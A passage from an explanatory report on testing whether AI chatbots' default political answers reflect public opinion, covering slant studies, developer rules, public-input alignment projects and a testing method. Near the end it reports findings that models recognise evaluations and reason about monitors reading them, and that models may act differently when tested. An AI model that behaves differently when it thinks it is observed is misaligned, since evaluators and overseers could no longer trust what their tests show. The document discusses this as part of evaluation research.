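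Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate newer models' answers to the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The same method had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so only the largest of these differences is meaningful.

### Perceived slant

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied which party models' replies seem to favour. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared replies by 24 models on 30 political topics, two replies at a time, for a total of 180,126 evaluations.

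*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at about four times that of Google's models, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Because Democrats also saw the slant, Republican hostility to the models can't fully explain it.

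Readers saw less slant in replies from models told to be neutral, and trusted those replies more. The neutral replies used more words like "complex" and "balance". Google's reply on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and added that there is "no widespread consensus on this issue". Readers can check that statement against polls because, unlike a list of arguments, it is a claim about public opinion.

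Hall himself warns that readers may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as not neutral. Likewise, a reply that accurately reports majority support for a policy may look partisan if the policy is closely associated with one party.

### Why the four designs disagree

| Study | What readers judged | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Whether they approve of a reply | How many people are on each side |
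| Zhang and colleagues | Which of four replies they prefer | What people think about political issues |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Whether a reply represents their view | Whether the reply also includes views nobody holds |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Which party a reply favours | Whether either side finds the reply useful |

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model, but it represented the most viewpoints on OvertonBench's political questions. Across the seven models that both studies tested, those with more slant tended to cover more viewpoints (a correlation of 0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a possible trade-off, since a bland centrist reply can avoid slant by leaving views out. That is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

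Readers in the slant study judged xAI's Grok models to be the second most left-leaning of the eight companies' models, but in the approval study Grok's default answers pleased both sides about equally. The model may have changed, since the approval study used a later version, and the questions were also different. Grok's replies also leaned left on some issues and right on others, which can produce an average near zero.

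Stray and colleagues object that adding another perspective to a reply always improves its coverage score, even though a longer list may be harder to read and may annoy people. This is true of the formal definition, but in OvertonBench readers rate the whole reply, so an extra paragraph for the other side could lower their ratings and therefore the score.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring validity alongside coverage. If people hold four views on the tax and a reply lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4, or 75 percent, and its validity is 3/5, or 60 percent, because nobody holds the other two. It also matters who supplied the list of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to cover more perspectives, and one with 3 billion parameters beat a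 model with 20 billion on an automated test. But another model had written the perspectives that counted as correct, and people had only reviewed them. Such training can produce replies that present many views without anyone having asked the public what its views are.

A reply on gun control that satisfied the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws would represent the majority, but it would probably seem slanted toward Democrats and lose the approval of gun-rights supporters. A balanced reply would probably seem less slanted and get more equal approval from the two sides, but fewer of the 61 percent might feel that it represented their view.

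## Balance set by developers and balance built from public input

Developers ask for balanced answers, which is a simpler explanation for the balance than any in the survey data. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules under which their models should present several views on contested questions and, on most moral and political questions, not take a side.

Models don't always follow published rules, so a rule proves little about any particular reply. But rules can influence replies through the people who rate them during training. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for people who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater who follows a guideline on objectivity will choose the balanced reply about the wealth tax even if she firmly supports the tax. The reward model then learns from her choice, but the data don't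 show whether she was following her own preference or the guideline.

### Anthropic's traits and its test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two ways of making Claude even-handed, one of which is character training. This uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that come closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, and it lists seven that concern politics. Under one, Claude should answer so that nobody can tell whether it is liberal or conservative. Under another, Claude is generally willing to give opinions, but on subjects like abortion, gun control and immigration it should inform people or discuss different perspectives without taking sides. None of the seven traits depends on how many people hold a view.

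The other method is the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to use them, so the same model may take sides in those products.

Anthropic measures a model's political balance by sending it two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic health care policy and one about Republican health care policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Some pairs ask for a persuasive essay, others for a funny story or the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

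| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the first four scores as about equal. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because the model was tested without a system prompt, and Anthropic says a system prompt can appreciably affect the result.

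Another weakness is that a Claude model graded Claude. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time. Graders that agree can still share a mistake, though. They also sometimes disagreed about noncommittal replies, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people see it differently, while Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked. So whether a bland middle answer counts as even-handed can depend on the grader.

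A high score also doesn't mean that a model's replies are balanced, because a model can get full marks by writing equally good one-sided essays for each side. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, but only 34 percent of its replies acknowledged an opposing view, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Anthropic first published 28 percent for Sonnet and corrected it eleven days later, so early news reports may have the lower number.)

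For the same reason, the test can't show how many people hold each view. Suppose 90 percent of a country's people want a wealth tax and a model writes equally strong essays for and against it. If public opinion reversed, the same essays would earn the same score. A model that put nine times as much effort into the essay for the tax would fail both before and after the reversal, even though its effort matched public opinion before it. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or some other measure of their importance. That would change how much each topic counts, but the two sides of a topic would still count equally.

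### What the rules say about consensus

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 treats settled and unsettled questions differently. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should still say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also answer yes when someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and calling that question complex would violate the Spec.

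Anthropic similarly wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Under that constitution, Claude should be reticent mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people don't like it.

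If a model follows these rules, a balanced answer suggests that it was trained to treat the question as unsettled, which is close to the opposite of a consensus. This is only weak evidence, because a model can misclassify a question and the rules don't base "settled" on any poll.

OpenAI's Spec comes closest to doing so where it tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. It doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and the two standards can conflict. If 30 percent of a country rejects a well-supported finding about vaccines, their view would get almost a third of the reply based on acceptance and perhaps a sentence based on evidence. The rule for factual questions favours evidence. No evidence can settle how much fairness matters compared with growth, so the attention given to each view on the wealth tax would have to depend mostly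 on acceptance. But OpenAI's example reply gives each side about a paragraph.

The Spec also covers users who insist that the model pick a side. In its example of an approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and answers "yes". A model that did this in a multiple-choice survey would give researchers an answer that doesn't represent anyone's opinion, including the model's.

OpenAI has changed its rules without any matching change in public opinion. The first draft, from May 2024, had a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". When a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. By October 2025, the rules gave a very similar sentence as an example of a violation. In that case, the user said that taxes are bad and, unlike the flat-Earth user, asked the model to change his mind. Even so, the later rules clearly allow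 more persuasion on request.

OpenAI released the newest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Objectivity is still the default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

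The ban on guessing works against the incentive Li and colleagues described to state the most common view. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that tone may shift with the context, but objectivity should change only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see the change. The article also says that OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that its current models don't fully follow it.

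### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Governments can also ask for balance. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in guidance to write the principles into their contracts.

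The order covers federal purchases rather than consumer chatbots, but companies sell much the same models to the government and consumers. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's post on even-handedness as a response to the administration's campaign. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported its own tests. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes about 500 test questions, some emotionally charged, on which the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less political bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of such bias. That estimate depends entirely on OpenAI's definition of bias, and it is hard to reconcile with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's finding that readers from both parties saw a leftward slant in OpenAI's models.

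The order may have given companies a reason to publicise their neutrality, but it can't be the source of the balanced style. Anthropic was already training on its traits in early 2024, and OpenAI's first Spec made objectivity a default that May. The order also doesn't require models to give the majority opinion, so a model could meet both principles without representing what Americans think.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. Developers must choose training data, training methods and wording, and each choice favours some views over others. People also disagree about what neutral treatment would be. The wealth tax reply, for example, presents two positions, so it leaves out people who would rather abolish income tax and people who would cap fortunes outright. Adding their views would mean deciding how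 much space each deserves, and refusing to answer would favour people who are happy with present tax rates.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, since it can be a matter of degree. A model can decline to answer, present the range of reasonable views, or tell the user about a possible bias in its reply. Developers can disclose how they built the system, and users can have a choice of models with different leanings, so that no single model has to be neutral. None of these approximations requires measuring public opinion. Their argument against full neutrality is convincing, but some departures from neutrality are larger than others, so the gap between 97 and 66 percent on Anthropic's test is still useful to know.

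### OpenAI's survey on default behaviour

Other projects start by asking people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec.

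On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, fairness and honesty, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI interprets this as broad support for the Spec, which is probably right. But GPT-5 had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having GPT-5 rank the replies without the Spec would have shown how much of the agreement came from training.

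OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists what OpenAI did with the results. OpenAI clarified a rule so that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people through their particular characteristics. Many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It put off another popular proposal, erotica for consenting adults, until it has better safeguards.

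These may well be good decisions, but they show that the survey was advice to the company, not a vote. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, wrote the proposals itself or had a model write them, and never showed participants the final wording. Participants' support for objectivity also means that they favor a style of answer, not that they agree on any issue.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the same participants for their reasons and published the criteria they used, about 15,000 for 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, they wanted arguments for and against, and evidence from real trials. On average, they gave a negative rating to taking a clear, one-sided stance. One participant wanted the model to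 stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming.

CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks the model to leave out religious commentary and another asks for the relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria, and for this prompt it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

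They also publish their scoring formula, which makes it possible to find its oddities. In the full version, a reply that meets a criterion earns

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

and the total is then divided by the highest achievable score. If 16 people rate a criterion 4 on average, it is worth 4 × 2 = 8 before that division. A criterion that a participant wrote in has only one rating, the author's own. If that is 9, it is worth 9 × 1 = 9, so one person's strong wish can count for more than the milder wish of sixteen.

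To test the scores, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores ordered about 75 percent of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. This gap is expected when people disagree, because even a score that always matches the majority will often differ from an individual's choice.

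### A constitution from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on principles from the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative of US adults, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, a website that groups people who vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

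The organisers favoured statements with support in every group. Polis measures this by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares together. Suppose one group has 80 percent of the participants and the other has 20 percent. A statement that 95 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small group accept has 80 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70 percent of each group accept has less support overall but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The rule protects the smaller group, but it can pass over the statement with the most overall support.

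The constitution built from the input of 1,000 Americans in 2023 shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written itself. It put more stress on objectivity, and one of its principles tells the model to prefer balanced information that reflects all sides. A balanced style therefore had documented public support, at least among these participants. When Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, the model trained on the public one showed less social bias on a standard test, but the two models had similar political leanings on OpinionQA. Public agreement on how a model should talk about politics apparently did little to bring its answers closer to public opinion.

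### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to find agreement on the issue itself within small groups, typically of five people. They described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, for example whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
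3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The system writes new candidates that take account of the criticisms, and selects among them in the same way.

The voting rule affects the outcome. A reward model in ordinary post-training follows the Borda count, under which the minority's reply about the tax could win once two clumsier versions of it were added. The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one always wins. In the tax example, 60 percent of people prefer the majority's reply to each of the others, so it wins however many versions of the minority's reply are added.

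The experiments involved 5,734 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants, offered a bonus for doing well, rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats a skilled mediator. Views within a group often moved closer together after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues found that the statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, and they replicated the main results with a demographically representative assembly of British people.

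This is much better evidence of agreement than a default answer, because the people who contributed their views also judged the resulting text. Still, only a few people agreed on that particular text, and another group of five might settle on a different one. The second model's predictions are also a weak point, since language models often guess individuals' opinions badly, but here the participants could object to the result.

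### A guarantee for minorities

*Generative Social Choice*, first published in 2023 by Sara Fish and colleagues, combines language models with the mathematics of voting. The system uses people's opinions to write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population, so no single statement has to serve everyone.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Fish and colleagues guarantee that no group of at least 20 people has a justified complaint. Such a group would have one if all its members rated some other statement at or above a certain level, and each member rated their assigned statement below that level.

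Suppose 60 people support the wealth tax and 40 oppose it. Everyone rates texts for their own side 5, balanced texts 3 and texts for the other side 1. A list of five balanced texts would break the guarantee, because the 40 opponents would all rate a text against the tax 5 but rate every text on the list 3. A list with three texts in favour and two against would satisfy the guarantee and also show roughly how the population divides.

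The guarantee becomes very weak if the list has only one statement, as when a chatbot gives a single reply. A group must then include all 100 people to have a valid complaint. The balanced text therefore meets the guarantee, but so does a text entirely for or entirely against the tax.

The proof also assumes that the language model always finds the best statement for a group and correctly predicts how people would rate it. Real models don't, and in a 2025 sequel Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia work out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model is only approximately right. In a trial on how far chatbots should personalise their answers, the original system produced five statements, and most of a sample of 100 US residents felt well represented by them.

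All these systems come with a record of who was consulted, what they said, and how their input was combined, but an ordinary default answer has no such record.

| | Whose views | What they contributed | How the system combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer | No named population | Nothing collected for the question | No stated rule |
| CoVal, core version | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Criteria and ratings | Up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings |
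| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Proposed rules and votes | Support within every opinion group |
| Habermas Machine | The members of each group | Opinions and criticisms | Schulze method, on predicted rankings |
| Generative social choice | The people surveyed | Opinions in their own words | One statement for each equal share of people |

This kind of record lets outsiders who disagree with the result try another method. The full version of CoVal is public, so a researcher who thinks the core version neglects minorities can take the conflicting criteria about Senegal and combine them under a different rule.

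## How to test what a default answer represents

Anyone with a chatbot, a recent opinion survey and a spreadsheet can test what the chatbot's default answers represent. The test needs many questions because a single answer usually fits several explanations.

1. Name the population and the summary that the answers might represent, for example the share of US adults in 2026 who favour each policy. Do this before collecting any replies, since among enough groups one will match by luck.
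2. Choose about 50 yes-or-no questions from a survey of that population. Include some on which nearly everyone agrees and some that split people evenly. The majority should say yes to some and no to others.
3. Ask the chatbot each question about 20 times, each time in a new conversation and in an ordinary user's words, with no persona and no list of options.
4. Score each reply 1 if it favours the policy, 0 if it opposes it and 0.5 if it takes no side. The average is the model's stance on that question. Keep a count of each kind of reply too.
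5. Repeat with the question reversed ("Should taxes stay as they are?" instead of "Should taxes go up?"), with the two sides named in the opposite order, and in other languages.
6. In separate conversations, ask what percentage of the population would say yes. Models often estimate a population's answers much better than they reproduce them.
7. Draw a graph with one point per question, with the share of people in favour on the horizontal axis and the model's stance on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.

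### Scoring replies that take no side

Step 4 takes the most judgement. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without requiring the model to choose one, five of the models picked an option for at most one of the 62 propositions, and no model did so more than 76 percent of the time.

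Two of the researchers then read 100 of the replies that hadn't picked an option. Sixty-three argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and 6 refused to answer. The two readers disagreed about 18 of the 100, often over what counts as a refusal. When the prompts demanded a clear stance, they disagreed about only 5 replies in 200. Default answers are therefore harder to score than the answers in most published tests, so two people should score a sample independently. If another model scores the rest, its scores on that sample should match theirs.

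The way a test counts balanced replies can greatly change the result. Suppose 90 of 100 replies are balanced and 10 favour the policy. Scoring the balanced replies as 0.5 gives a stance of 0.55, but leaving them out gives a stance of 1. With the 0.5 scoring, a stance of 0.7 could come from 70 replies in favour and 30 against, which matches how a 70/30 population divides, or from 40 in favour and 60 balanced, which matches only the population's mean.

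Some replies present both sides of an issue and add that nine in ten people support one of them. Such a reply reports a consensus without taking a side, so researchers need to count claims about public opinion separately and check them against the survey.

### The slope

In this invented example, 90 percent of people favour allergy labels on food, 70 percent favour a higher minimum wage and 50 percent favour a wealth tax. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean opinion on each question is the share in favour. The table shows how four kinds of model would answer.

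| Model | 90% in favour | 70% in favour | 50% in favour | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks mean opinion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| States the most common view | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2.5 or 0 |
| Always balances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shrinks halfway to the centre | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With three equally spaced questions, the slope is the difference between the first and last stances divided by 0.4, the difference in public support between those two questions. For the model that states the most common view, the slope therefore depends on which side the model takes on the wealth tax. Adding questions about proposals that 30 and 10 percent of people favour solves this problem. The model's stances are then 1 on the first two questions, 0 or 1 on the tax, and 0 on the last two, and the slope is 1.5 either way. The slopes for tracking and balancing stay at 1 and 0.

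A slope between 0 and 1 means that the model's stances differ from one another less than people's opinions do. If b is the slope, the line has the form

stance − c = b × (share of people in favour − c),

where c is the point toward which the stances shrink. It equals the line's intercept divided by 1 − b. In the last row of the table, b and c are both 0.5, so each stance is half as far from the centre as people's opinion is. Stances of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 have the same slope, but their intercept is 0.4, so c is 0.8. That model shrinks toward agreeing with the policy, not toward the centre.

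Questions on which the public is evenly split can't show whether a model tracks opinion or always balances, because its stance would be 0.5 either way. Adding more of these questions doesn't help, since estimating the slope of stance against public support requires questions with different levels of support. At 55 percent support, the two kinds of model differ by only 0.05, which is about the standard error of a stance based on 100 one-sided replies.

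A low slope can also come from errors that have nothing to do with the centre. Suppose people's support on five questions is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and the model's stances are 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The stances are exactly as spread out as people's opinions, but the slope is 0.8. The reason is that

slope = correlation × (spread of stances / spread of people's shares),

where the spreads are standard deviations. Here the correlation is 0.8 and the ratio of spreads is 1. A model that truly shrinks its stances to 80 percent has a correlation of 1 and a ratio of 0.8. Morris and Leff's slope for GPT-5.2 had the same ambiguity.

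The average stance can also hide a change in behaviour partway along the line. A model that takes the majority's side in a third of its replies and balances in the rest has a slope of 0.5 on those five questions. But its stance is 0.67 on both the 70 percent and 90 percent questions, so the model doesn't distinguish a majority from a consensus. The graph shows this as two flat stretches with a jump between them.

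### Baselines and sampling error

The slope measures a pattern, so the test also needs a measure of accuracy. A simple choice is the average gap between the model's stance and the share of people in favour. In the three-question example, always balancing gives gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.2. Always stating the most common view gives gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.3. A model with an average gap of 0.2 is therefore no more accurate than one that always balances, whatever the question.

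A model that answers by coin toss also has an average stance of 0.5 on every question. Only the counts of each kind of reply distinguish it from a model that balances both sides, because half of its replies favour the policy and half oppose it. The comparison with random answers matters because some models' survey answers are split almost equally among the options, whatever the question. Comparing two random halves of the survey's respondents shows how closely any model could reasonably be expected to match the survey. With 1,000 respondents, the halves will usually differ by no more than a few percentage points.

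Adding questions improves the estimate of the slope more than adding replies to each question. Suppose a model's stances typically fall 0.2 above or below the line because it leans in different directions on different issues. With five questions at the levels of support above and 200 replies to each, the slope has a standard error of about 0.32, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5. Spreading the same 1,000 replies over 50 questions, with 20 replies to each, lowers the standard error to about 0.11.

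Testers should also ask each question in several wordings. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings with differences this small, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Twenty replies to one wording can look very consistent and still misrepresent the model's stance.

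### Groups within the population

A model can match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these two percentages still gets the total right, at 50 percent, but is off by 60 points for each group. The estimates in step 6 should therefore cover groups as well as the total.

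For default answers, which don't speak for any group, the equivalent check is to refit the line using each group's opinions instead of the whole population's. Evenly split questions can help show which group the answers lean toward. If 90 percent of people favour a policy, at least 80 percent of each half of the population must favour it, so a high stance fits both halves. If support is 50 percent overall, but 80 percent in one half and 20 percent in the other, a stance of 0.8 shows a clear lean toward the first half.

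Survey estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 50 respondents, the standard error of a percentage can be up to 7 percentage points, before accounting for any flaws in how the survey chose them.

### Answers that list several views

Scoring a balanced reply as 0.5 ignores which views it contains. Coverage and validity take those views into account. Coverage is the share of people's views that a reply includes, and validity is the share of a reply's views that people hold.

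Yang and colleagues illustrate a version of these measures with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Lassoing cattle matches two of the people's ideas and making a swing matches a third, so coverage is 3/4. Nobody suggested a lash, so validity is 2/3. If a researcher counts the two lasso ideas as one, coverage falls to 2/3. Researchers applying these measures to opinions must therefore first decide which statements express the same view.

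A model can score higher on validity than real people do by keeping to common ideas. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature of five small models from 0.3 to 1.0 on tasks like this one, average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50 and average validity fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A second sample of people covered far more but had a validity of only 0.90, because real people have some ideas that nobody else in the sample has.

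A test needs a list of views drawn from the population and an explicit scoring rule. For a 60-question benchmark, Fu and colleagues changed the scoring prompt to credit a reply for including a person's view among others, instead of requiring it to match that person as a whole. The new rule suits replies meant to list many views, but scores under the two rules aren't comparable.

Neither measure depends on how many people hold a view. If a question has two sides, a reply that presents both gets full marks for coverage and validity whether people split 50/50 or 90/10. The percentages from step 6 do account for how many people hold each view, but the total error can be small even when the model misses an answer entirely. In another example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a group splits 70, 20 and 10 percent across three answers, and a model estimates 70, 30 and 0. The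 total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model has left out an answer that one person in ten chose.

### Question formats and reversed wording

Step 3 avoids answer options because they can change what the model says. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to the propositions by choosing an option and by writing a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with them when writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. Both formats forced the models to take a side, so neither format shows what they do by default.

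*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare many models, citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. This defence is reasonable for overall direction. Röttger and colleagues also found both models on the libertarian left under every wording, although rewording sometimes moved a model by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. But the slope test depends on answers to individual questions, which can be unreliable even when the overall lean is stable. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them and limiting conclusions to those situations.

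The changes in one direction may have little to do with politics. A model that tends to agree with whatever statement it is given, or to disagree when it writes essays, could produce them without any political leaning. Repeating the test with the statement reversed can reveal such a tendency.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents running on the same model discuss 12 statements on questions such as whether abortion should be legal. After each round, they measured each agent's agreement with the statement and with its negation. They then estimated how much a general tendency to agree explained the changes in opinion. This tendency was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen2.5 7B, which tended to disagree.

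A reader can estimate a model's tendency to agree by comparing its replies to a statement and to its opposite. Suppose a model agrees in 80 percent of replies that taxes on the wealthy should go up, and in 60 percent that they should not. The second figure implies 40 percent support for raising taxes. The average of 80 and 40 percent is 60 percent, which is the better estimate of the model's support. Half the difference, 20 percentage points, is its tendency to agree.

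However, averaging can make a model look moderate when it isn't. A model that always agrees has stances of 1 and 0 on two opposite wordings, which average to 0.5. Reports should therefore show the results for each wording as well as the average. Brockers and colleagues also use entropy to identify where neutral averages come from. In GPT-4o mini and Grok, they came mostly from neutral answers, while in Llama and Qwen they came mostly from probability spread over several different answers.

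If the test includes a multiple-choice check, the order of the options and their labels both need shuffling. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favoured the label "A" when it was no longer the first option. They tried every order for questions with up to six options, but limited OpenAI's models to 50 orders because of the cost. That limit still covers all 24 orders of a four-option question.

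### Old surveys and models that recognise a test

An error in either the survey or the model can produce the same gap between them. If support for a policy has fallen from 70 to 55 percent since the survey, a model that matches today's opinion will appear to be 15 points off. Question wording, respondent selection and translation can have similar effects. Researchers testing a model in another language also need to decide which public to compare it with. If a chatbot takes the same positions in Arabic and English on questions where Egyptians and Americans disagree, it can't match both publics.

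Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

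A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its answer, and these findings don't concern political opinions. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour. It could make default answers to opinion questions more cautious, or it could have no effect on them.

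Researchers can partly check whether a model's answers depend on its awareness of being tested by asking the same questions in a pollster's words and in ordinary conversation, such as one with someone deciding how to vote on a local tax. If the model's stances differ, its answers to the pollster's version are a poor guide to what users see. If they match, awareness of the test probably matters little, although the model could have recognised both versions as tests.

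### Applying the result to new questions

Someone who has tested a model on 50 questions may want to rely on it for a question that no pollster has asked. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for researchers who use models in place of human participants. They argue that a good match on some questions doesn't justify treating models and people as interchangeable on others, and they set two conditions for doing so.

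One condition is that the model's training data must not contain the test questions. If a model has memorised the published results of the 50 questions, its performance on them will overstate how well it does on new ones. Few researchers check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which used new material. A tester can avoid the problem by using questions that pollsters first asked after the model's training data ends. A tester who cares only about a fixed list of 300 questions can instead test a random sample of them. The result will hold for the whole list even if the model has memorised some of it.

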